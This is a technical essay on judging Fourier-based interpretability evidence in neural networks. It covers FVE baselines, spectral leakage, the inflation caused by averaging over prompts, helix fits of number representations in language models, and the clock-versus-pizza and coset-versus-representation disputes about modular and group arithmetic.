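For smooth signals, a better comparison is a set of random signals with matched autocorrelation, meaning that values a given distance apart are about as similar as in the real data. A neuron's largest FVE must then exceed what smoothness alone produces. The match must be approximate because the complete autocorrelation around a cycle determines the energy at every frequency. Random signals that matched it exactly would have the same FVE as the neuron, so the neuron could never exceed them. A researcher can instead fit the autocorrelation with a simple curve that declines steadily with distance and generate the random signals from that curve.

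### Untrained networks

An untrained network shows how much structure comes from the architecture and the inputs alone. Consider a ReLU neuron with one independent Gaussian weight for each value of a and each value of b, and no bias. Its activations on the 113 × 113 grid are random but not independent, because every cell in a row shares the same weight for a. About 85% of their variance lies in the 224 components, out of 12,768, that depend on a alone or b alone. The neuron's best frequency explains about 5% of the variance on average, roughly 30 times the figure for independent noise. Shuffling the row labels and column labels separately preserves this structure, but shuffling individual cells would not.

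Li and colleagues made this comparison for the weights of their network with four inputs modulo 47. They plotted each neuron's share of power at its strongest frequency before and after training, and the share after training was almost 100% for every neuron. The formula above gives an average of 16% for a single list of 47 independent Gaussian weights, so training accounts for nearly all of the concentration.

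In Sager and colleagues' networks with p = 31, a neuron's strongest frequency accounted for an average of 0.667 of its weight power under standard training. By the same calculation, random Gaussian weights for both inputs would give about 0.17.

### Held-out inputs

Researchers can control for the number of coefficients by testing the fit on held-out inputs. Adding Fourier components always improves the fit on the original inputs, but if the activations are just noise, the fraction of variance explained on held-out inputs averages below zero.

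*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) combines this with a shuffled baseline. It models a language model's activations for a number as a helix, which is a straight line plus waves. The researchers fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers, substituted the fitted activations for the real ones on the other 20% and measured the effect on the model's answers. The helix still did better than a baseline built from principal components. When they randomised the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix no longer had a causal effect, which suggests it isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

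Testing on randomly held-out inputs doesn't rule out smoothness as the cause of a high score. With 113 inputs, fitting the three lowest frequencies to a straight line on 80% of them would give a score of roughly 80% on the rest, because most held-out points have neighbours among the fitted ones. Holding out a block at the end of the range is a harder test. The fit to the line would fail there, because the waves must return to their starting value after 113 steps while the line keeps rising. A fit to a genuine wave would still predict the block, because the wave continues into it.

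### Other symbols and other frequencies

A baseline can also use inputs that shouldn't have the pattern. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked the Fourier frequencies in the number embeddings of eight language models. The top 63 matched perfectly across models, but not when the researchers used random word pieces instead of numbers. A handful of frequencies were also stronger than the rest in the word-piece embeddings, though power was spread much more evenly than for numbers, so an uneven spectrum alone wouldn't have distinguished numbers from word pieces.

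The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, so this choice was also made after seeing the data. But if two sets of 63 frequencies were drawn at random from 500, typically only about 7% of the frequencies in the combined sets would appear in both.

When researchers measure accuracy after keeping or removing a few strong frequencies, a natural baseline is to do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen frequencies. Sager and colleagues made this comparison in five networks with p = 31, averaging 20 random draws per network. The table gives the test accuracy under standard training.

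| Number of frequencies (out of 15) | Keep the strongest | Keep random ones | Remove the strongest | Remove random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| 6 | 86% | 40% | 19% | 62% |
| 12 | 100% | 90% | 2% | 13% |

Guessing would give about 3% accuracy, so six random frequencies, at 40%, already preserve a good deal of accuracy, and twelve preserve most of it. The 86% for the six strongest frequencies is impressive mainly in comparison with that 40%. The strongest frequencies did better than the same number of random ones in every network, for every number of frequencies from 2 to 14.

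*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* shows that a chance level can be well above zero. Its transformers learned addition modulo 113 in two "languages", each with its own symbols for the numbers. For each language, the researchers found the eight directions in which the activations varied most between answers. The two sets of directions overlapped by 0.944 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.211 for random directions and 0.216 for separately trained models. When the researchers kept only the five strongest Fourier frequencies, accuracy averaged 94–100%, but they didn't compare this with five random frequencies. Random ones would probably have done much worse, since five out of 56 would usually include few or none of the strongest.

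## What changes when the inputs are numbers or text positions in a language model?

In modular addition, the list of inputs is complete and wraps around, because p−1 is followed by 0. Ordinary whole numbers continue without end and never wrap around, so any list of them has to stop at an arbitrary point. The cutoff often depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units (tokens) a language model reads. GPT-J has a single token for every whole number up to 361, GPT-2-XL up to 520, and Llama 3.1 up to 999. Text positions are even harder to analyze, because each position occurs in many different texts and the activations there also depend on the text.

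### One clean wave can look like several

A wave with period 10 makes 9.5 cycles over the 95 numbers from 0 to 94, but the standard Fourier waves all make a whole number of cycles. None of them matches it, so its power spreads over several of them, an effect called spectral leakage.

The shares are easiest to work out for a complex wave, exp(2πifn/N), which can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 that makes f turns as n runs through its N values. The Fourier transform measures how much of the wave lies at an allowed frequency k by turning each arrow back at the rate of k turns and averaging the results. If f equals k, all the arrows then point the same way and their average has length 1. If f is half a cycle off, they fan out evenly over a half-circle and their average has length 2/π, or 0.637. Power is the square of this length, so when f is 9.5, which is half a cycle from both 9 and 10, each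 of those frequencies holds 40.5% of the power.

A frequency δ cycles away from the wave's own frequency explains approximately (sin πδ / πδ)² of the variance. Frequencies 8 and 11 therefore explain 4.5% each, and the last 10% is spread over the other frequencies, with smaller shares farther away. A real cosine gives nearly the same shares unless its frequency is very low. A neuron that follows this wave perfectly would fall far short of a cut-off that requires one frequency to explain 85% of its variance, and it takes four frequencies to explain 90%. If the list also included the numbers 95 to 99, the best frequency would explain 100%.

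In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a prominent peak at period 2 in GPT-J's activations for 360 consecutive numbers. The peak was no longer prominent with 361 numbers, probably because of leakage. A wave of period 2 makes 180.5 cycles over 361 numbers, which should cut its peak to 64% of its former height, while a wave of period 10 makes 36.1 cycles and should keep 98%. They call this sensitivity a limitation, but kept period 2 because it passed their later causal tests.

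### Chosen periods, trends and tapers

One remedy is to drop the whole-cycle rule and fit a cosine and sine of period 10 directly by least squares. On the numbers 0 to 94, this fit explains 100% of the example wave's variance. However, it gives up orthogonality, so only the R² of the joint fit has a clear meaning. Searching for the best period also raises the R² that can arise by chance, which is already high for short cycles.

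Trends cause a different problem. If an activation grows with the size of the number, its values at the two ends of the range differ, and whole-cycle waves have to reproduce the jump between them. Suppose the activation is 0.1n + cos(2πn/10) for n from 0 to 99. The line has a variance of 8.3 and the wave 0.5, so period 10 explains about 5% of the total. If we subtract the best-fitting line first, period 10 explains almost 100% of what remains. Both percentages are correct, but the second leaves the line's variance out of the denominator. Fitting the line and the wave together is clearer, because we can then report that the line explains 94% of the total variance and the wave adds the other 6%.

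*2 digit subtraction*, a study of a one-layer transformer trained to subtract, gives an example of detrending. It takes each attention head's contribution to each neuron as a function of the number the head attends to, subtracts a line and then computes the spectrum. Many peaks had "feet", meaning extra power in the frequencies on either side. Feet would appear if a wave fell between two allowed frequencies or if its height changed along the range. A fit with a line, three key frequencies and their neighbours accounted for about 97% of the variability. Replacing the real signals with this fit lowered accuracy only from 99.94% to 99.68%, but leaving out the feet raised the loss more than tenfold. Keeping only the tallest frequency of each group can therefore remove part of the signal that the network uses.

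Tapering shrinks the signal towards zero at the ends of the range. A common taper, the Hann window, multiplies the centred activations by a smooth curve that is 1 in the middle of the range and 0 at the edges. For a wave halfway between two frequencies, this raises the share of variance in the nearest two from 81% to 96%. For a wave that completes a whole number of cycles over the range, it lowers the share at the wave's own frequency from 100% to 67%. Tapering helps with finding peaks, but the resulting fraction describes a reweighted signal in which numbers near the edges barely count.

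### What averaging over prompts removes

A language model has different activations for the 7 in "chapter 7" and the 7 in "at least 7". To get one value per number, researchers often average the activations over many prompts that contain it, then fit waves to the averages. Averaging removes the variance between prompts with the same number before the fraction of variance explained is computed.

Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of a wave over the input numbers, with variance 1, and an unrelated part that depends on the rest of the prompt, with variance 9. The wave explains 10% of the neuron's variance. If we average the activation over 10 prompts per number, the variance of the unrelated part shrinks to 0.9, and the wave explains 53% of the variance of the averages. With 100 prompts per number, it explains 92%, although the neuron hasn't changed. With enough prompts, this percentage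 would approach 100% even if the wave explained only a tiny part of the neuron's variance.

An FVE computed this way describes only the averages. Multiplying it by the averages' share of the neuron's original variance corrects the inflation. In the example with 100 prompts, the averages keep 10.9% of the variance, so multiplying the 92% FVE by 10.9% gives the original 10%.

### Zhou and colleagues: waves over the possible answers

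Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, avoided the problem of an incomplete list of inputs by looking for waves over the possible answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, each phrased in one of five ways. The model answered 99.74% of unseen problems correctly. They then multiplied the output of a single attention or neuron layer by the model's final weights. For every prompt, this gives the layer's contribution to the score of every number from 0 to 520, so the list of answers is complete.

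They transformed the lists for the last 15 layers and averaged over the test problems. The high-frequency peaks lay near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The neuron layers also had strong low frequencies, which the attention layers lacked. The waves in this transform have periods 520/k, which include all four of these periods, so they don't leak. The waves are not exactly orthogonal over a list of 521 numbers, but the overlap between two cosines is only about 0.004.

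The paper describes these spectra as approximately sparse and labels the ten tallest high-frequency components. This is weaker evidence of sparsity than an FVE, because many small components can together explain more variance than a few tall ones. For the problem 15 + 93, though, the five largest components of the final logits are enough to give 108 the highest score.

The main evidence comes from removing frequencies. Zhou and colleagues replaced each layer's output with the closest vector that contributes nothing to the number scores at the chosen frequencies. They separated low from high frequencies at k = 50, just below the component with period 10 (k = 52). The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

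| Frequencies removed | From attention layers | From neuron layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (periods above 10.4) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High (periods of 10.4 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this split. The model's answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, when low frequencies were removed from the neuron layers, and by less than 6 when high frequencies were removed from the attention layers. So the model gets the rough size of the answer mostly from low frequencies in the neuron layers and the last digit mostly from high frequencies in the attention layers.

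The evidence for waves is weaker at low frequencies, because any smooth curve has most of its power there. Removing the low-frequency components shows that the model needs a broad hump of scores around the right answer, but the model may not build that hump from waves. A smooth curve is less likely to produce the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

Pre-training seems to supply them. The same architecture trained on addition from scratch had no such peaks and reached only 94.4% accuracy, though its wrong answers were off by at most 2. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached 54% from scratch but 100% with frozen number embeddings from a pre-trained model, across five random starts. However, peaks in embeddings don't guarantee usable information. *Convergent Evolution* reports them even in networks where a linear readout can't recover the last digit from the embeddings.

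### Fitting a helix to the activations

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the activations themselves in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, using the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. At each token, these models keep a list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. They took this list at the token for the first number, a, reduced it to 100 principal components and fitted a helix by least squares. The helix combines nine functions: a itself, plus a cosine and a sine at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

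All four periods divide 100, so each wave completes a whole number of cycles over the numbers 0 to 99. Over the same range, however, the line has a correlation of −0.78 with the sine of period 100, so there is no neutral way to divide the explained variance between those two. The sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight of the nine functions can explain any variance.

The models process text from left to right, and the same words always come before a, so the activation at this token for a = 7 is the same for every b. Averaging over b therefore doesn't affect the fit. But the fit only describes numbers that follow those particular words.

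FVE could never have favoured the helix over principal components. Nine principal components explain at least as much variance as any nine fitted functions, since PCA picks them to do exactly that. The researchers therefore compared the fits by activation patching:

1. Run the model on a problem a + b and store the activation at a.
2. Run it on a different problem, a′ + b, and replace the activation at a′ with the fitted version of the stored one.
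3. Measure how much the logit for the answer to a + b rises.

They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of problems and did the same for other tasks. The table gives each fit's largest rise at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise from the real activation. A value above 100% means the fit raised the logit more than the real activation did. "Circle" is the helix without its linear component, and the polynomial has nine terms.

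| Task | PCA | Helix | Circle | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

For addition, the helix does better than PCA, although PCA keeps at least as much variance. So PCA keeps some variance that matters little for addition and drops some that matters a lot. PCA does better on three of the other tasks, which suggests the activations contain structure the helix misses. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream hurt performance on addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

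The evidence is stronger for some of the four periods than for others. Between 0 and 99, a wave of period 10 completes ten cycles, so we can check nine times whether it repeats. A wave of period 100 completes only one, so that range can't show that it repeats. Longer ranges don't help, because GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests the model represents three-digit numbers differently. The researchers say they were cautious about low frequencies and chose period 100 partly because we count in tens. They also fitted the period-100 helix without the numbers ending in 3 and found that 3, 13, ..., 93 landed roughly where expected, but any smooth curve would pass that test.

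A straight line isn't precise enough to explain how GPT-J adds. A line fitted to the first 50 principal components had an R² of 0.997, but adding numbers along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right over 80% of the time. The numbers 0 to 99 have a variance of 833, so the unexplained 0.3% is 2.5, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.6, far too large when the answer has to be exact.

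At some layers, patching the last token, where the model produces its answer, worked better with a nine-parameter helix in a+b than with 27 principal components. The result was weaker for Llama 3.1-8B than for the other two models. In GPT-J, the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one.

### Counting characters to break lines

To predict a line break in text with a fixed line width, a model has to count the characters already on the current line, though its input consists of tokens of varying length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it at widths of 15, 20, ..., 150 characters.

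A linear fit to the activations after an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. A curve can also give an R² this high if it keeps advancing in one direction, so the fit alone doesn't show that the counts lie along a straight line. To see the shape, the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six components captured 95% of their variance. The researchers also trained a classifier with one set of weights for each count, and six components captured 82% of the variance of those weights.

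The 95% is a share of the variance between averages, so it doesn't measure how much a single token's activation varies with the count. The averages may also mix the effect of the count with that of line width, because a count of 148 can occur only in text wrapped at 150, while a count of 10 occurs at every width. This concern has some support, since the paper reports features that respond to the same counts but to different line widths.

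Their interventions show that the six directions still matter. Setting the subspace of the leading components to zero hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In one prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they replaced only the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for other character counts, and this was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

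The curve has ripples, and so do the similarities between its points. Neighbouring counts have similar averages, counts further apart have negative similarity, and at still greater distances the similarity becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this "ringing" to fitting many distinguishable points into few dimensions. Ideally each count would resemble only its neighbours, but that would take many dimensions. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the largest Fourier components of that similarity pattern and drops the rest.

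A small calculation shows the effect. For points on a circle, a very narrow peak of similarity contains all frequencies about equally. Keeping the constant and the first two frequencies uses five dimensions and gives

1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ,

where θ is the angle between two points. This is 5 at θ = 0, falls to −1.25 at about 104 degrees and climbs back to 1 on the far side of the circle. No point was meant to resemble the one opposite. The similarity is left over from the missing frequencies.

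The researchers also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point was attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all others, and ripples appeared again. Both models place the points on a circle to avoid edges, so they explain the ripples better than the behaviour at counts of 1 and 150.

### Is a wave the natural description of a count?

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved that the waves PCA finds in smooth data are also the principal components of word embeddings learned from how often words occur near each other. The proof assumes that how often two words co-occur depends only on how far apart they are in time, which they found describes months and years in real text well. Months repeat in a cycle, so each wave makes a whole number of cycles and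 the embeddings form a closed loop. Years don't repeat, so the waves generally don't make a whole number of cycles and the curve stays open. In both cases, slower waves have larger amplitudes and faster ones add ripples. The predicted shapes also match the internal representations of large language models.

A standard Fourier transform is therefore a poor fit for an open curve, even when waves are the right description. If the co-occurrence of years falls off very slowly with distance, the first component is half a cycle across the whole range. The transform approximates that half cycle with a sum of whole-cycle waves, and frequency 1 explains only 72% of its variance. A whole-cycle fit to character counts also implies that a line with 150 characters has similar activations to a line with one character, and there is no reason to expect that.

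Localised bumps are the main alternative to waves. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in Haiku that each respond to a limited range of counts, with about two active at a time, and that together reconstruct the curve closely. The ranges get wider as the count grows. A wave has the same width everywhere, which is one reason Fourier components explained up to 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. If the bumps were evenly spaced and equally wide, FVE would be little help in choosing between the two descriptions, because such bumps are themselves sums of a few waves.

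The better argument for waves comes from how the model uses the curve. Some attention heads compare the character count with the line width, and their weights shift one curve along the other so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. Waves make this easy because moving along by a fixed number of characters rotates each cosine–sine pair by a fixed angle, which a weight matrix can do. Most rippled curves can't be shifted this way. A polynomial curve can, since (n+1)² is n² + 2n + 1, but its points lie further from the origin as n grows, while waves keep theirs at a constant distance, which is useful in a network that repeatedly rescales its activations.

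The case for waves is stronger for the last digit of a number, since last digits repeat every ten numbers. But a model doesn't necessarily compute with the same cycle that the concept has. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) cites evidence that Llama-3.1-8B handles several cyclic tasks through ordinary base-10 addition.

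## Can different algorithms give the same value?

Two networks can have waves at the same frequencies and the same FVE but compute their answers differently. For modular addition, the main alternative to the clock algorithm is the pizza algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues discovered it in small transformers trained on addition modulo 59 (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). Some of their transformers had ordinary attention, which can multiply signals from a and b. In others, they kept attention constant, so it could only add the signals.

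### The pizza algorithm

With w = 2πk/p as before, the two algorithms compare as follows.

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb | The same |
| 2 | Add the angles, which requires multiplying coordinates | Average the two points, then double the angle of the midpoint |
| 3 | Score each answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)) | Score each answer c by \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| · cos(w(a+b−c)) |

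The midpoint of the two points is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoint's direction is either half the angle of the sum or that angle plus a half turn. On a 12-hour clock, 2+3 and 6+11 both make 5, but the first midpoint points to 2.5 hours and the second to 8.5 hours, on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling either angle gives 5, since 2 × 2.5 is 5 and 2 × 8.5 is 17, which is also 5 on the clock. Before the doubling, the midpoints for each sum lie in two opposite wedges of the disc, like slices of a pizza.

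A network can double the angle without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t for every t. ReLU neurons can compute the absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one such network. For one of its circles, 44 neurons together doubled the angle, and a weighted sum of their activations closely matched a wave in the doubled angle.

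The method's weakness is the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Hours 1 and 7 add up to 8, and hours 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both midpoints lie at the centre, so all the scores are zero. The network needs circles with other frequencies to get these pairs right.

### What the two algorithms have in common

The clock and pizza algorithms both need the same circles in the embedding. Zhong and colleagues measured how circular an embedding is by taking its first four principal components and averaging the share of variance that the best single frequency explains in each. The result was about 99.8% for both their example clock network and their example pizza network.

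Measuring individual neurons doesn't distinguish the algorithms either. A pizza neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the midpoint's two coordinates. Up to scale, this sum is always cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) for some phase φ. Without a bias, a pizza neuron is therefore the idealised ReLU neuron, so every neuron in a perfect pizza network would pass Nanda and colleagues' 85% cut-off.

### Tests that separate them

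Zhong and colleagues' first test uses the logit of the correct answer. In the clock formula this logit is the same for all inputs, while in the pizza formula it depends on a−b. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is the average standard deviation of the correct logit among inputs with the same a−b, divided by its standard deviation over all inputs. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

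The second test, gradient symmetricity, measures how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings. A pizza network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so moving a's embedding has the same effect as moving b's in the same direction. In the clock algorithm, the effect of moving one embedding depends on where the other is. The average cosine similarity between the gradients for a and b was 99.4% for the pizza network and 33.4% for the clock network.

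Zhong and colleagues also restricted the embeddings to one circle at a time. The pizza network's accuracy then dropped to zero at particular values of a−b, as the formula predicts, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a−b. With three circles, the pizza network answered 91.4% of inputs correctly and the clock network 100%.

A network's architecture only roughly predicts its algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, most networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm and most with strong attention learned the clock algorithm. But after several tries they found a wide network with full attention that had learned the pizza algorithm, based on its distance irrelevance of 0.156 and gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, so many networks may use neither algorithm.

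### Why each formula explains 81% of the other

FVE can distinguish the two algorithms if we fit both formulas to the same logits. Zhong and colleagues did this for the pizza network, one circle at a time. The clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the pizza formula about 99%. Without the pizza result for comparison, 75% could have seemed like decent support for the clock algorithm.

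Sager and colleagues fitted clock functions to artificial pizza logits and pizza functions to artificial clock logits, and found an overlap of 81% in both cases.

A short calculation gives the same figure. The formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Over all inputs and answers, this factor varies independently of cos(w(a+b−c)). Its average is 2/π and the average of its square is 1/2, so the squared correlation between the two formulas is

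(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

A squared correlation is the same in both directions, so each formula explains 81% of the other.

The clock formula explained 95% of the variance of the logits in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which is more than it could explain if the logits followed the pizza formula. Sager and colleagues measured 57% and 42%, both lower than the value for perfect pizza logits, but concluded that none of their networks uses the pizza algorithm.

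They based this conclusion on how much the fraction of variance explained increases when the pizza functions are added to a fit that already contains the clock functions. The increase is 0.19 for artificial pizza logits, but it was at most 0.0012 in any run of the trained networks, compared with 0.001 for pure noise. Chance explains an increase that small, because fitting 30 extra functions (a cosine and a sine for each of the 15 frequencies) to the 29,791 logits for p = 31 would pick up about 0.1% of the variance of noise. The trained networks also had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, even higher than that of Zhong and colleagues' clock network.

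The test rules out the pizza formula but doesn't account for the variance that both formulas miss. Under standard training, this remainder had a correlation of only 0.235 between networks with different starting weights. Sager and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks don't share a second method.

### Two pizzas can look like a clock

The logits can also hide a pizza. Zhong and colleagues found that each of the three main circles in their pizza network had a partner circle with twice the frequency. The partner scores the answer c by

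−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is strongest when a and b are opposite each other on the main circle, which is where the main circle fails. The formula explained 97–98% of the variance in the logits when the network used only the partner circle.

The clock formula would explain none of the variance in the partner's scores, because cos(w(a−b)) averages to zero. But if a network adds these scores to those of the main circle at 0.42 times their strength, the dependence on a−b nearly cancels, and the clock formula explains 99% of the variance of the total. Adding the pizza function to the fit would raise the FVE by only about 0.0006, too little for Sager and colleagues' test to detect. Gradient symmetricity would still detect the pair, because both circles use sums of embedded points.

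This is only a possibility. In the network Zhong and colleagues studied, the partner circles had little influence by the end of training, and accuracy was still 99.7% without them.

A network without attention can also produce logits that match the clock formula. Suppose a layer has many neurons of the form ReLU(cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+ψ)), with φ and ψ spread evenly and independently around the circle. If each neuron contributes to the score of c in proportion to cos(wc+φ+ψ), the total is an exact multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)). Sager and colleagues' networks have separate weights for a and b, so their neurons can have independent phases. The clock formula then describes their output, but this doesn't show that any part of the network multiplies coordinates as the clock algorithm does.

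### Are the clock and the pizza really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that networks with ordinary and constant attention run the same algorithm. They downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In each, they applied PCA to the weighted sums, before the ReLU, of neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance and the points filled a disc, as the pizza's midpoints do. After the ReLU, the neurons in both networks were most active when a was close to b. They found the same pattern in hundreds of other networks and concluded that the clock circuit does not occur naturally.

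Part of this evidence is again a high share of variance. Zhong and colleagues' clock network could carry the products it needs in the remaining 1%, and a small component can strongly affect the output. In the idealised ReLU neuron, for instance, the useful sum component has only 11% of the variance. The two networks still differ sharply in distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity. The newer results show that the two networks' neurons receive similar inputs, but I would not yet conclude that the networks compute the answer in the same way.

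The disagreement is partly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats the clock and the pizza as two versions of one scheme, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. In the network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all of these sets. The clock and the pizza are the same algorithm at this level of description, but they are different if the description also has to specify how the network gets from two circles to a score.

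### Representations and cosets

A similar dispute concerns networks trained on the group of rearrangements of five objects. The numbers modulo p also form a group, with addition as the operation.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For modular addition, the matrix of a can be a rotation by the angle wa. For rearrangements, we can use 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates. Shuffling never changes the sum of the coordinates, so we can remove one dimension to get the 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation. The sign representation assigns 1 to a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number.

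Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use these matrices directly:

1. Convert the two inputs, a and b, to matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices to get the matrix of the combined element, ab.
3. Multiply the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix, and score the candidate by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries).

The trace is highest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when the candidate is correct. The clock algorithm is a special case, because the trace of a rotation by angle θ is 2cos θ.

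Much of their evidence consisted of fractions of variance explained. In a network with 128 neurons, the scores predicted from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits. These representations also explained nearly all the variance of the input embeddings and 94% of the variance of the output weights. In 119 of the neurons, terms from the standard representation explained 88% of the variance. The terms that depend on ab explained only 11.3%, but removing them raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

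*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* repeats the set-up and reaches a different conclusion. The key concept is a subgroup, a set of elements closed under the group's operation. For example, the rearrangements that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, because doing two of them in a row also leaves it in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. The 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5 are a coset of this subgroup. There are 25 such sets, one for each pairing of an object with a position, and knowing which of them contain a rearrangement is enough to identify it.

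In this account, each neuron checks for one coset. Its weighted sum has one part from each input, and each part takes only a few values, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The two parts cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement is in the neuron's coset. So if the neuron is active, the answer lies outside the coset, and the output weights favour those answers. The network combines many such checks and doesn't need to multiply matrices.

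### Which evidence failed to discriminate

The share of variance in the standard representation can't distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose one part of a neuron's weighted sum depends only on where object 1 goes. That part has five possible values, and once we subtract their average, the standard representation explains 100% of its variance. A neuron that checks for a coset therefore looks the same by this measure as a neuron that stores entries of a matrix.

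The fit to the logits has the same problem. Suppose a network scores each candidate by the number of objects it puts in the same position as the correct answer does, which is the number of cosets the two share. The trace of the 5 × 5 matrix equals this number, and the trace of the standard representation is always one less. This constant difference doesn't affect the variance explained. The sign representation doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because the even rearrangements and the odd ones are also cosets. The 84.8% therefore supports both accounts equally.

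Most of the ablations don't distinguish between the algorithms either, because a coset network also needs the components that Chughtai and colleagues removed. The coset researchers could not replicate the more specific claims. Except for the sign representation, they found no evidence that the embeddings store representation matrices or that the neurons multiply them.

A stricter measure of variance gave positive evidence for cosets. It compares the variance of a neuron's inputs within cosets with their total variance, and for most neurons the ratio was less than one in a million. The standard representation alone doesn't predict this, because it allows 16 free coefficients for each input, while a function that depends only on the position of object 1 has four once we subtract its average. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

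### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that both groups of researchers had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the network learns a small set of vectors that each of the representation's matrices only reorders. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron belongs to one ordered pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons.

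This structure makes a neuron's weights constant on cosets and restricts them to one representation. It also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors for the other representation has ten members, so its circuit needs at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using each one to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input:

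1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer is above its other scores.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which this difference is too small to change the answer.

They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and the calculation took about a third of the time needed to check every input. The coset explanation didn't guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network.

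A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof's bound may be too loose. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this for their coset proof. A high guarantee is more informative because it shows that the explanation captures enough of the network to predict its answers. All 100 networks had neurons that were restricted to one representation and constant on cosets, yet Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks. So having both properties doesn't determine how a network computes its answer.

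Interventions can be ambiguous too. The coset researchers swapped embeddings, changed signs and added noise, and the effects matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network they knew could not fit the coset explanation, and the results still supported that explanation.

### The single-model-significance fallacy

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they use models to predict brain activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe the "single-model-significance fallacy", the mistake of counting it as evidence for a model that this one model explains significant variance. In their simplest example, a significant linear correlation shows that two variables are related, but the relationship need not be linear. Similarly, if a model predicts how a brain region responds to new images, the region must contain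 information about the images, but it may compute its responses differently from the model.

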